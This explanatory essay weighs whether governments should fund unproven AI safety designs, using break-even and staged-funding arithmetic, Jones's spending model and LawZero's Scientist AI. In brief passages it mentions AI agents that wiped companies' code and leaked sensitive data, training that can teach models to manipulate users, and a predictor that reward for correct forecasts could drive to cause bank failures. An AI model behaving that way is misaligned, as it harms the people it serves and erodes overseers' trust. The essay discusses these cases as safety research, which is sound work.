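# Should governments fund AI safety research that has not shown it can lead to working systems?

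## What the dispute is about

Several governments now fund research into making artificial intelligence safe. Some of the money goes into testing and improving AI systems that companies already sell. Some goes to teams that want to build AI differently, so that it is safer from the start, but nobody has yet shown that the central ideas behind these designs work. LawZero (2026), a non-profit in Montreal, announced in September that Canada and Germany would give it up to C$300 million for one such design.

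A typical request for this funding comes from a well-known team with good papers, some theory and perhaps a small demonstration. The team cannot show a working system because it needs the money to build one. If the government refuses, nobody may ever find out whether the idea works. If it agrees, the public may pay for years of salaries and computer time and get a system that fails, or one that works but that nobody uses.

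Three terms recur in this dispute. Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models on very large amounts of data, and even their engineers struggle to predict how a model will behave in a new situation. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. Chip designers have used it for decades, and some of the disputed proposals would extend it to AI. A proof covers only what is in the specification, so it doesn't reveal mistakes or omissions in the specification itself.

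### Four questions inside "credible path"

People who doubt a proposal tend to complain that it has no credible path to a working system. The phrase runs together four questions:

- Is the system possible at all, at the size and in the setting where people need it?
- Does the team know a sequence of steps from today's technology to the finished system, or is there a gap in the middle?
- Would the people who build and run AI adopt it, given what it costs them in money, speed or capability?
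- Would it arrive in time, before other AI has made it pointless or done the harm it should prevent?

A system can be technically feasible but unlikely to be adopted, as an invented example shows. A university team asks for £30 million over six years to build an AI that recommends drug doses in hospitals and attaches to each recommendation a proof that the dose stays within written safety limits. It has a version that works for a dozen drugs, so the system is probably possible. The remaining steps are tedious but clear. Pharmacists write down the limits for the next hundred drugs, then the next thousand, and the team extends its proofs. But hospitals seem unlikely to adopt the system. In one case out of five the prototype finds no proof and gives no answer, while hospitals can already buy software running on a frontier model that always answers. That software also improves every few months,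 and the project would take six years.

Another team asks for the same sum to develop a tool that would detect when a frontier model is about to deceive its user by examining the model's inner workings. AI companies would want this tool and could install it quickly. But nobody knows whether those workings contain a readable signal of deception, and after the first year the team plans only to follow up on whatever it finds.

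Research money can settle whether the deception signal exists, and even a clear negative result would be useful. It does little for the dosing system, where the serious doubt is whether it will have customers. A regulator who required proofs for automated dosing would help that team more than another £30 million.

A proposal can also look promising on each question and still be more likely to fail than to succeed, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose an official puts the chance of a good answer to each of the four questions at 70%, assuming the earlier answers were good. The chance of four good answers is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

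### Why governments pay for research at all

The standard economic case for publicly funding research goes back to two papers from around 1960, one by Richard Nelson and one by Kenneth Arrow. Both economists had ties to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that was then studying how the military should buy new technology.

Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) starts from the gap between what research is worth to society and what it is worth to the firm that pays for it. Basic research seldom produces something a firm can patent and sell. Much of its value comes from helping other people's research, often in industries where the firm does no business. A company with few product lines has little reason to look for unexpected findings, because it is less likely than a diversified company to be able to use them. A firm worried about surviving the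 next few years will also put little weight on profits twenty years away.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information and asked why markets handle information badly. One reason is risk, since nobody can predict the output of research from its inputs. A firm cannot properly insure itself against failure, because an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution. Buyers also cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. Once someone has bought the information, they can reproduce it at little or no cost.

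Patents help only in part. Arrow gives the example of a metal that is found, through elaborate tests, to resist high heat. In principle, everybody who uses the metal for its heat resistance should pay the discoverer, and so should any inventor who is prompted to test chemically related metals. No workable patent law could collect all those payments, and if one could, the price would keep people from using knowledge that costs almost nothing to share. Arrow concluded that private enterprise will spend less than the ideal amount on research, and that the shortfall will be greater for more basic research.

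That argument is about total spending, so it gives an official a reason to have a research budget but very little help in choosing what to spend it on. Arrow wrote that, in principle, a government should fund research until the next dollar brings as much expected social benefit there as it would elsewhere. But he called such calculations tenuous and thought the best hope was to go by past rates of return, which don't exist for a kind of AI that nobody has built.

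Arrow advised funders to begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in, because early evidence barely separates good approaches from bad ones. A comment printed with his paper, by RAND's Charles Hitch, describes what can happen otherwise. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps chose aircraft by flying prototypes that companies had built with their own money. Later, the Air Force chose between drawings. Companies made optimistic estimates at the drawing stage, the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic ones, and after the award it had only one supplier. Officials who compare proposals for unbuilt AI also have no prototypes to test.

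Economists have since argued over parts of this case. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to research subsidies but finds that the evidence still supports the general presumption that private spending is too low. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of his early work but changed his mind on two points that matter here. He no longer liked to explain public research simply as a remedy for market failure, since universities and public laboratories work in their own ways and were never mere substitutes for firms. He also came to think that he and Arrow had been too ready to treat uncertainty in terms of probabilities. In many of the cases he and his colleagues had studied, the people involved had not imagined what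 would happen, let alone assigned it a probability.

His example is the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the mismatch showed Shockley that the physics was incomplete. A reviewer who had insisted on a correct list of steps beforehand would have had trouble approving the project. This is a problem for anyone who wants to fund only projects whose steps are known. It is also a problem for the 24% calculated above, which assumes that an official can put a number on each answer. The example is a weaker argument for any particular proposal, because many projects with no clear steps failed.

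### Does AI safety research fit the argument?

In some ways it fits very well. If a laboratory finds a method that stops AI systems from causing a disaster, the benefit reaches people who never buy its products, including its competitors' customers. The laboratory can charge for only a fraction of that benefit. Competition further weakens the incentive to do safety work, because a company that spends a year on safety while its rivals spend the year on capability may lose its market. Company leaders have more or less acknowledged this. *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (CityNews, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, which would need coordination across the industry, and that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed.

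Companies have a commercial reason to make AI reliable, since a bank will not keep a chatbot that invents account balances. The useful question is therefore which safety problems companies will neglect. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) expects them to fix visible failures that lose customers or invite lawsuits, such as bad customer service and crashing autonomous cars. He expects them to neglect basic research into why models develop unexpected abilities, because it is expensive and brings little immediate revenue. He also expects gaps in protection against theft or sabotage by foreign states, and in dealing with failures that arise when many AI agents interact, where it may be unclear who is liable. This division is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about incentives,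 not on a count of what companies fund.

The practical issue for an official is additionality, the extent to which public money causes research that would not otherwise have happened. Chris Borges and Yutong Deng argue in *Innovation Lightbulb*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, that public research adds to private research rather than displacing it. Their evidence is that American agencies paid for early AI programs, chatbots and work on neural networks decades before companies turned such work into products. This is good evidence for funding early ideas that industry can later develop.

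A wholly new design for safe AI is a slightly different case because it may compete with the companies' own systems. If it worked and customers wanted it, investors would have a reason to fund it. Supporters of government funding can fairly answer with Arrow's points about risk and copying, but those points are weaker if the team plans to sell a product than if it plans to publish everything it learns.

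### Three forms of funding

Governments have three main ways of paying for this work. One is competitive grants, where many researchers apply, reviewers compare the applications, and the funder makes many fairly small awards. Britain's Alignment Project works this way. This method follows Arrow's advice about variety most closely and limits the loss from any one mistake, but a small grant will not pay for building a large system.

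A government can also put a single programme director in charge, with personal authority to choose, redirect and end projects. The usual model is the American defence research agency DARPA. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) followed it in its Safeguarded AI programme, parts of which it has since cancelled. A director can make several teams work on linked pieces of one idea, which is hard for a grants panel to do, but the programme then depends heavily on the director's judgement.

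The government can instead make a large award to a single institution, as Canada and Germany have done with LawZero. This suits work that needs permanent staff and a lot of computing power, but it gives up variety and leaves the funder with one supplier and no rival to compare it with, somewhat like Hitch's Air Force.

Kraprayoon would match the form of funding to the maturity of the technology. He suggests quick, small grants for fundamental questions, and notes that an earlier American scheme of this kind linked more than 10% of its projects to transformative results. Where researchers can already agree on clear technical results and dates for reaching them, he favours dedicated research organisations with a single goal. He would leave higher-risk programmes that bear on national security to DARPA and its counterpart in the intelligence services. New designs for safe AI are hard to place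 on this scale. Their open questions are often fundamental, which favours small grants, but the experiments that might answer them can need the budget of a mature project. The obvious compromise is staged funding, in which the government pays in steps and decides after each whether to continue, change or stop the project, but this works only if the government is willing to stop.

### How much money is involved

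Public spending on AI research is small next to private investment. The official US totals come from NITRD (2026), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, and its earlier budget tables. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers public contracts and grants in several countries as well as private investment.

| Money | Period | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
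| US federal AI research, actual | fiscal 2023 | US$3.1 billion | NITRD |
| US federal AI research, enacted | fiscal 2024 | US$3.0 billion | NITRD |
| US federal AI research, requested | fiscal 2025 | US$3.3 billion | NITRD |
| US federal AI research, requested | fiscal 2026 | US$2.8 billion | NITRD |
| US public AI contracts and grants | 2013–2024 | US$20.4 billion | Stanford HAI |
| British public AI contracts | 2013–2024 | US$1.6 billion | Stanford HAI |
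| German public AI contracts | 2013–2024 | US$505 million | Stanford HAI |
| US private investment in AI | 2025 | US$285.9 billion | Stanford HAI |

In 2025, American private investment in AI was about 14 times what the US government had committed to AI in contracts and grants over twelve years. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research funding, because private investment also pays for products, sales staff and data centres. CSIS describes the federal total of US$3.3 billion for fiscal 2025 as money invested, but NITRD's table lists it as a request. Either way, it is far below the US$16 billion that a national commission recommended in 2021 for that year.

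None of these totals lists safety separately. NITRD sorts federal computing research into twelve areas, and AI safety is not one of them. Much of the money goes into using AI. For example, Government Executive (2026) reported that the budget request for fiscal 2027 includes US$1.2 billion for AI at the Department of Energy, with a focus on improving energy systems. A single safety award can therefore be a large share of safety funding but a very small share of AI funding overall. Canada's national AI strategy gave the country's AI Safety Institute C$50 million, according to CityNews, which is a sixth of the maximum that LawZero could receive from the two governments together.

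### The case on each side

Supporters of funding such research early argue that nobody can show a new kind of system works until someone has paid to try it, so a government that requires a demonstration first is leaving the risk to another funder. Arrow's argument suggests that private funders will often decline. Supporters add that the possible harm from unsafe AI is very large, that the sums are small compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable, and that a safe design that arrives ten years late may protect nobody. On this view, a government should expect most of the projects it funds to fail and should judge them as a group.

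The sceptics reply that all this is true of every unproven idea, good or bad. They argue that high stakes are a reason to work on AI safety but don't help an official choose which design to fund. If a large enough disaster can justify funding any small chance of preventing it, the argument never rules anything out, and the estimates behind it are uncertain. At the Montreal conference where Canada announced the LawZero money, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained that figures such as a 10% chance of extinction are gut feelings presented as measurements, CityNews reported. The sceptics add that the money and, perhaps more importantly, the few good researchers could instead be making the systems people already use somewhat safer. A large programme also becomes harder to stop once it has staff and buildings and ministers have praised it.

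Supporters and sceptics of this funding can agree that a design will probably fail but might work, and still disagree about whether to pay for it. They need to argue about how low the odds of success can be before a given sum is too much to spend.

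## How likely must success be? RAND's break-even test

Nobody knows how likely an unbuilt AI design is to work. It is easier to work out how likely it would have to be for a given sum to be worth spending. That figure is the break-even probability, the lowest chance of success at which a programme's expected benefit equals its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ benefit if the programme succeeds

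A programme that costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it worked breaks even at a 10% chance of success. An official has a reason to fund it if they think the chance is around 20%, and to refuse if they think it is around 2%.

RAND applied this method to AI safety in March 2026, in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to the summary on Society Speaks (2026), a website where visitors vote on policy claims, the analysis examines whether such an investment would be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. RAND had used similar reasoning in an October 2025 report, which its topic page *September 11 2001 terrorist attacks* describes as looking for what must be true for measures against AI risks to be worth their cost. Neither analysis requires a forecast of whether a particular design will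 work.

### Working out the threshold

Suppose a programme costs $300 million and, if it succeeds, will cut the chance of a $1 trillion AI disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit of success is then 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so the programme needs a 30% chance of success to break even. If success would cut the chance of disaster by a full percentage point, the expected benefit is $10 billion and a 3% chance of success is enough.

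The cost and the disaster are the same in both cases. The threshold differs by a factor of ten only because of the assumption about how much good the finished system would do, so it makes sense to test a range of assumptions.

The table below applies the break-even test to an invented national programme costing $10 billion, about three times CSIS's figure for federal non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The numbers illustrate the method and are not RAND's results. The last row values each life at $10 million, roughly what US agencies use when they write safety rules.

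| Loss the programme might prevent | Effect if it succeeds | Benefit | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary AI accidents costing $50 billion a year | 10% less damage for ten years | $50 billion | 20% |
| A $1 trillion disaster | 1 point less likely | $10 billion | 100% |
| A $1 trillion disaster | 5 points less likely | $50 billion | 20% |
| A $10 trillion disaster | 1 point less likely | $100 billion | 10% |
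| The death of all 340 million Americans | 0.01 points less likely | $340 billion | 3% |

In the second row, even guaranteed success would only repay the cost. In the last row, success would have a very small effect on the loss, but the loss is so large that a 3% chance of success is enough to break even.

Ordinary accidents, which have their own row in the table, deserve more attention than they usually get. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become routine because companies are adding unpredictable software to systems already so complex and tightly connected that nobody can foresee how failures will interact. AI agents have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. In earlier work with David Frelinger, Jackson described plausible incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions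 or more, all well below a national catastrophe. He argues that enough of them could cancel out much of AI's benefit.

The test is easier to check for ordinary accidents, because bills and insurance claims record their costs. But companies already want to prevent such accidents, so there is a greater risk that public money will fund work they would have done anyway. If there is an even chance that a company would have built the same system without public money, the expected benefit of the funding halves and the break-even probability doubles.

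### What counts as success

The chance to compare with the threshold covers adoption and timing as well as feasibility, and as before the chances multiply:

chance of success = chance it works × chance it is adopted × chance it is in time

If the three chances are 50%, 40% and 50%, their product is 10%, which is well above the 3% threshold but well below the 30% one.

An official can also start from the overall probability of success a programme needs and calculate how likely the design must be to work. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that companies would adopt a working system, and a 50% chance that it would then arrive in time. Multiplying these gives 10%, so the design needs a 30% chance of working to reach 3% overall. If the programme needed 30% overall, it would fall short even if the team proved that the design works. If a new law raised the chance of adoption to 80%, a 75%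 chance of working would be enough to reach 30%. A technical review therefore cannot show on its own that a programme passes the test.

### What staging changes

The analysis so far assumes that the government must pay for everything or nothing. Staged funding can turn a bad bet into a good one by letting the government pay for some information before deciding whether to fund the rest.

Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 10% chance of success, which would pay 800. Its expected value is 0.1 × 800 − 100 = −20, so a government that has to pay everything at the start should refuse.

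Now suppose the team can spend 10 on an experiment that shows for certain whether the project will succeed. The government pays the other 90 only if the result is good. Nine times out of ten, the government stops after losing 10. The expected value becomes 0.1 × (800 − 90) − 10, or +61.

No real experiment is that good, so suppose the test passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The chance that a project is good and passes is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, and the chance that it is bad and passes is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. The government pays the remaining 90 in 35% of cases, so the expected value is 0.08 × 800 − 0.35 × 90 − 10, or +22.5. More than three-quarters of the projects that pass are bad, but the plan is still worthwhile because the test removes most bad projects before the government pays the remaining 90.

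Small changes to this plan can use up the gain:

| Plan | Expected value | Lowest initial chance of success that breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay 100 at once | −20 | 12.5% |
| Pay 10, perfect test, then 90 | +61 | 1.4% |
| Pay 10, imperfect test, then 90 | +22.5 | 6.2% |
| Same test, but half the projects that fail it continue | +1.25 | 9.8% |
| Same test, but it costs 60 and leaves 40 to pay | −10 | 11.6% |

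In the fourth row, ministers keep funding half of the failed projects for political reasons, which removes nearly all the value of staging. The records of DARPA and its energy counterpart, ARPA-E, provide some evidence of how often real funders stop projects.

The fifth row matters especially for new AI designs. Funding in stages is very attractive if a small model can show whether an idea is sound, but if the only informative experiment needs a large model and most of the computing budget, the government must spend most of the money before it learns much. A cheap demonstration that nearly every project would pass doesn't solve this, because the expected value falls back to zero once the test in the third row passes about 58% of bad projects instead of 30%.

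The extra testing stage also takes time. If it delays the system enough to cut the expected payoff from 800 to 600, the +22.5 falls to +6.5. People who expect very capable AI within a few years may therefore reasonably want shorter stages than a research council would normally choose, or several stages run at the same time.

The calculation so far assumes that failure is worthless, which is a little unfair. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, calls for much more government money without assuming that anyone can solve alignment. He argues that if a major, concerted effort failed, policymakers would have learned something important. In the example above, paying all 100 at once would break even if what other people learned from each failure were worth about 22. But they learn this much only if the failure is clear and public. A team that runs out of money halfway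 through and publishes a few hopeful papers does little to settle the question.

### Jones and the effectiveness of spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). This counts only people alive now, and adding future generations would raise the total.

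But $100,000 is the value of removing the risk, and spending may not remove it. Jones splits the risk into a part that no amount of money could eliminate and a part that shrinks as spending rises, with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. His baseline assumptions are a 1% risk of extinction over about ten years, of which money could remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With these assumptions, the model gives an optimum of 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

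| Assumption | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

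Optimal spending is lower when spending works very well, because the country needs less of it, and also when it works badly, because much of it isn't worth buying. Below a certain level of effectiveness, the optimum is zero. To find that level, Jones multiplies the effectiveness of a year's GDP by the number of years of spending and by what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, the optimum is zero. His baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the optimum would be zero.

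Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These results depend on the ranges he chose. He drew effectiveness evenly from 0 to 0.99, a choice not based on any record of what safety research has achieved per dollar. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, raised the same issue, asking how much risk reduction each dollar was supposed to buy.

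The totals in the March 2025 draft also seem wrong. In the baseline case, each person gives up 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years, or about $134,000. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's own valuation. The likely cause is the factor of 10 in his rule. The model appears to include the extra risk reduction from spending for ten years instead of one, but not the tenfold increase in cost. Without that factor, the baseline result is 0.3, and by the same rule the country should spend nothing.

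The case for spending can still hold. With the other assumptions unchanged, the corrected result exceeds 1 once the initial risk is above roughly 3.3%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But his conclusion depends more on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending than the simulations suggest. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school, that he couldn't give an exact number for the best level of spending but that it was far above the current level. The school reported that his modelling puts the optimum at no less than 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

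A related model leaves out the chance that research fails. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for society would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even when the estimated risk is about 1%. That figure comes from comparing a world with risky AI to one where people pay every year for a guaranteed good outcome. Growiec and Prettner infer that underinvestment in alignment research is "colossal", but this follows only if research can come close to providing that guarantee.

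*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would harm them, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. If such an AI often had reason to leave people alone, the risk would be smaller and every threshold in this section would rise.

Jones's result is of limited use to an official assessing a single proposal, because it concerns average spending across a whole country, and one programme may be far more or far less effective than the average. She can still use the model to identify which number she most needs to ask the applicants about.

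### Are the probabilities only guesses?

A critic may object that these numbers are guesses that only look precise. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that people struggle to estimate the probabilities of rare or unprecedented events. Both a working AI of a new kind and the disaster it is meant to prevent would be unprecedented. Nelson's later work raises a deeper difficulty, since some of the outcomes that matter may be ones no one has thought of.

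The break-even test partly addresses this, because a rough range is sometimes enough. If reviewers' estimates of the chance of success range from 5% to 20% and the threshold is 3%, they can fund the programme without agreeing on a number. If the threshold is 10%, the decision depends on whose estimates are right. In that case, a cheap experiment might help them decide, but more arithmetic will not.

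The benefit is also a guess, and this is the harder problem. In the $300 million example, the threshold was 30% if success would make a disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely, and 3% if it would make one 1 point less likely. No data exist to determine which reduction is more accurate, so an advocate who chooses the reduction can largely choose the threshold. It would help if applicants had to state their assumed reduction in advance, and if someone with nothing to gain from the award also calculated the threshold under less generous assumptions.

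Another response is to favour spending that would be useful even if the guesses are wrong. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues require any measure they recommend to have low costs or clear benefits even if the risks they worry about prove unlikely. Some safety research could meet this standard. For example, a programme that improves tools for formal verification may help people who write aircraft software even if its AI never works. Governments would get no such benefit from a programme whose only useful product was the finished AI.

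### Can a huge stake justify anything?

At $10 million per life, the death of every American would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A $300 million programme would break even if it had about one chance in 11 million of preventing that loss. Supporters of almost any proposal, even a very bad one, could claim odds like that. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

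In Jones's model, a large stake doesn't guarantee a large budget, which partly answers this objection. In a third of his simulations, the right amount to spend was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

A better reply is the sceptics' own point that high stakes don't help an official choose between designs. The same $3.4 quadrillion applies to every proposal for preventing AI-caused extinction, but the proposals differ in how much each dollar would reduce the risk.

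Even a tiny chance of harm raises the chance of success a programme needs. The forum commenter observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse, and worried about the effect of a sudden, large increase in funding. Safety research can increase the risk if it makes AI more capable or gives users false confidence. Suppose a programme has a break-even probability of 3%, but also a 5% chance of doing as much damage as success would do good. It then needs an 8% chance of success. When the claimed chance of helping is one in 11 million, nobody can show that the chance of harm is smaller, so the calculation can't establish whether the programme is good or bad on balance.

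A sensible official would therefore give little weight to an argument that depends on such odds. A claimed 5% chance is different because experiments and the record of similar projects could raise or lower the estimate.

### What else could the money buy?

A break-even test compares a programme with doing nothing, but a government usually has other things it could fund. Suppose it can spend $300 million either on an unproven design with a 5% chance of a $10 billion benefit, or on improving the safety of existing models, with an 80% chance of a $1 billion benefit. The design is worth $500 million on average and the work on existing models $800 million. Both are worth well over their cost, but if the government can fund only one, it should choose the work on existing models. The design would need an 8% chance of success to match that work, compared with 3% to break even.

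The same amount of money could fund other work. For example, the Institute for Progress (IFP), where Fist and Khan work, wants Congress to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The maximum award to LawZero would cover between two and three years of that, although the money would come from a different government.

Supporters of unproven designs can reply that safety spending is so low that governments need not choose between these designs and other safety work. Fox put world spending on alignment at under $400 million a year in early 2025, a rough upper bound based on published estimates plus a generous margin for error. He calculated that if 11 countries with AI safety institutes (or plans for one) contributed 1% of their public research budgets, the total would rise almost tenfold. Jones has suggested to Stanford GSB that a tax on GPUs, the chips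 that companies use to train AI, could pay for safety research, which would take the money from AI development rather than from other safety work.

New funding does not immediately increase the number of researchers, though. If one institute uses a large award to hire twenty people who would otherwise have tested frontier models, the country loses that testing even if the testing budget stays the same. An official should count the lost work as part of the programme's cost. If that work would have been worth $200 million, the $300 million programme costs $500 million in total, and its break-even probability rises from 3% to 5%.

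Funders still have good reason not to put everything into the option with the highest expected value today. The first few million dollars for a neglected approach may fund experiments that show whether it deserves more, while the next few million for an established approach may only fund more of the same. This supports starting with a small grant for a new design and giving a larger one only if early results raise its chance of success above what the nearer-term work requires.

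## LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero began with a fairly small sum from philanthropists. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded the non-profit in June 2025 with about US$30 million, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, roughly the same amount in Canadian dollars. The Gates Foundation later added a major grant.

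In February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero. A source told The Globe and Mail that more than $100 million was under discussion. The same month, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

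Canada and Germany announced their joint commitment of up to C$300 million on 16 September. Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*, reported that Canada would contribute C$150 million and Germany €100 million. In *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 valued the German share at more than C$160 million, so the two shares add up to slightly more than the announced maximum.

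LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada, which the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C will help build. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that about 40 people worked at LawZero in July. Sam Ramadori, who runs it, hoped to have 100 within a year and eventually well over 300.

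LawZero's announcement gives no milestones, conditions or payment dates, and no reason why the governments might pay less than the maximum. If either government has published the terms, they are hard to find. Ottawa disclosed a little more about an earlier award to Cohere, announcing up to C$240 million for a C$725 million project (Government of Canada, 2025), so the public would pay at most a third of the cost. LawZero's announcement gives no total project cost to compare with the C$300 million.

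### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think the main danger in current AI comes from goals that nobody chose. Companies first train a model to imitate human writing, which may also give it human drives. They then reward it for answers that evaluators like, which can teach it to influence people when it should inform them. Scientist AI is an attempt to build an equally useful system without either kind of training.

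LawZero would start by rewriting the training data to present most text as a record of what someone said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states on a certain date that its product is safe. Scientist AI would treat this as evidence that the company made the statement, and would treat the product's safety as a separate question. The designers reserve plain factual form for measurements, proofs, program outputs, and hypotheses the system has to assess. Most of the data would be claims of unknown truth, so Patriquin's description of Scientist AI as built on demonstrably true and false statements is a simplification.

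A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely each statement is to be true. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability you get by adjusting an initial estimate for all the evidence. The Predictor should therefore treat a company's claim that its product is safe as evidence, whereas a model that had learned to imitate press releases would just repeat the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all similar products are safe, and that companies call 95% of safe products safe but also 80% of unsafe ones. The company's claim should raise the estimate only from 50% to 54%, because the company would probably have made it anyway. If an independent laboratory then passes the product, and such laboratories pass 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, the estimate should rise to 91%.

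Most of the data are claims, so the Predictor needs a way to learn about facts. When the data contain a claim, the system must consider its truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be good explanations because a single fact can account for many separate reports. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The system averages over several arguments made from these statements and can show them to the user.

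The Predictor has to forecast what people and AI agents will do without becoming an agent itself. If a system that predicts bank failures publishes a high probability, depositors may panic and the bank may fail. Rewarding the system whenever its published forecasts came true would therefore teach it to cause bank failures. LawZero's developers would instead score the Predictor only against a fixed set of data, and would choose between versions in the same way. A later training run could include the bank's failure as an ordinary event, but no version of the Predictor would get credit for causing it. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over many of them.

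Sometimes either of two conflicting forecasts would come true if the system made it. A bank might fail if the system predicted failure and survive if it predicted survival. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the choice between such forecasts falls to the code around the Predictor, which LawZero calls the Scaffold. Bengio and colleagues want the Scaffold to follow written criteria that outsiders can audit. This improves on a hidden goal inside a neural network, but someone still has to decide which outcome is better.

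The Scaffold would also block dangerous actions. Suppose an AI agent is about to install a software patch. The Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the agent installs the patch and if it does nothing. It converts both probabilities into odds, the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. If installing the patch would raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a set threshold, the Scaffold blocks it and can switch to a safer alternative. The table uses invented risks and a threshold that allows the odds to triple at most.

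| Patch | Chance of an outage without it | Chance of an outage with it | Change in odds | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine update | 0.1% | 0.2% | × 2.0 | Allow |
| Untested change | 0.1% | 0.5% | × 5.0 | Block |
| Repair that fixes a fault | 2% | 1% | × 0.5 | Allow |
| Change to a failing system | 10% | 20% | × 2.3 | Allow |

The Scaffold blocks the untested change, which adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, but allows the change to the failing system, which adds 10 points, because the threshold is relative. An operator would probably want an absolute limit as well. The guardrail would also check only for harms on a list that people have to write.

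### What LawZero has shown

The version of the paper dated 14 July 2026 contains a formal safety case. It concerns the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would be too likely to cause a serious harm even behind the guardrail. In simplified notation, the main result is:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they do in training, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is 100 million, the upper limit is 10%.

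The inequality is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a complicated harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose an attack on a power grid needs 20 separate approvals, and the Predictor has a 10% chance of wrongly giving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it gives all 20 is one in 100 billion billion. They argue that C is small because training never rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world, and so does not favour the rare dangerous versions.

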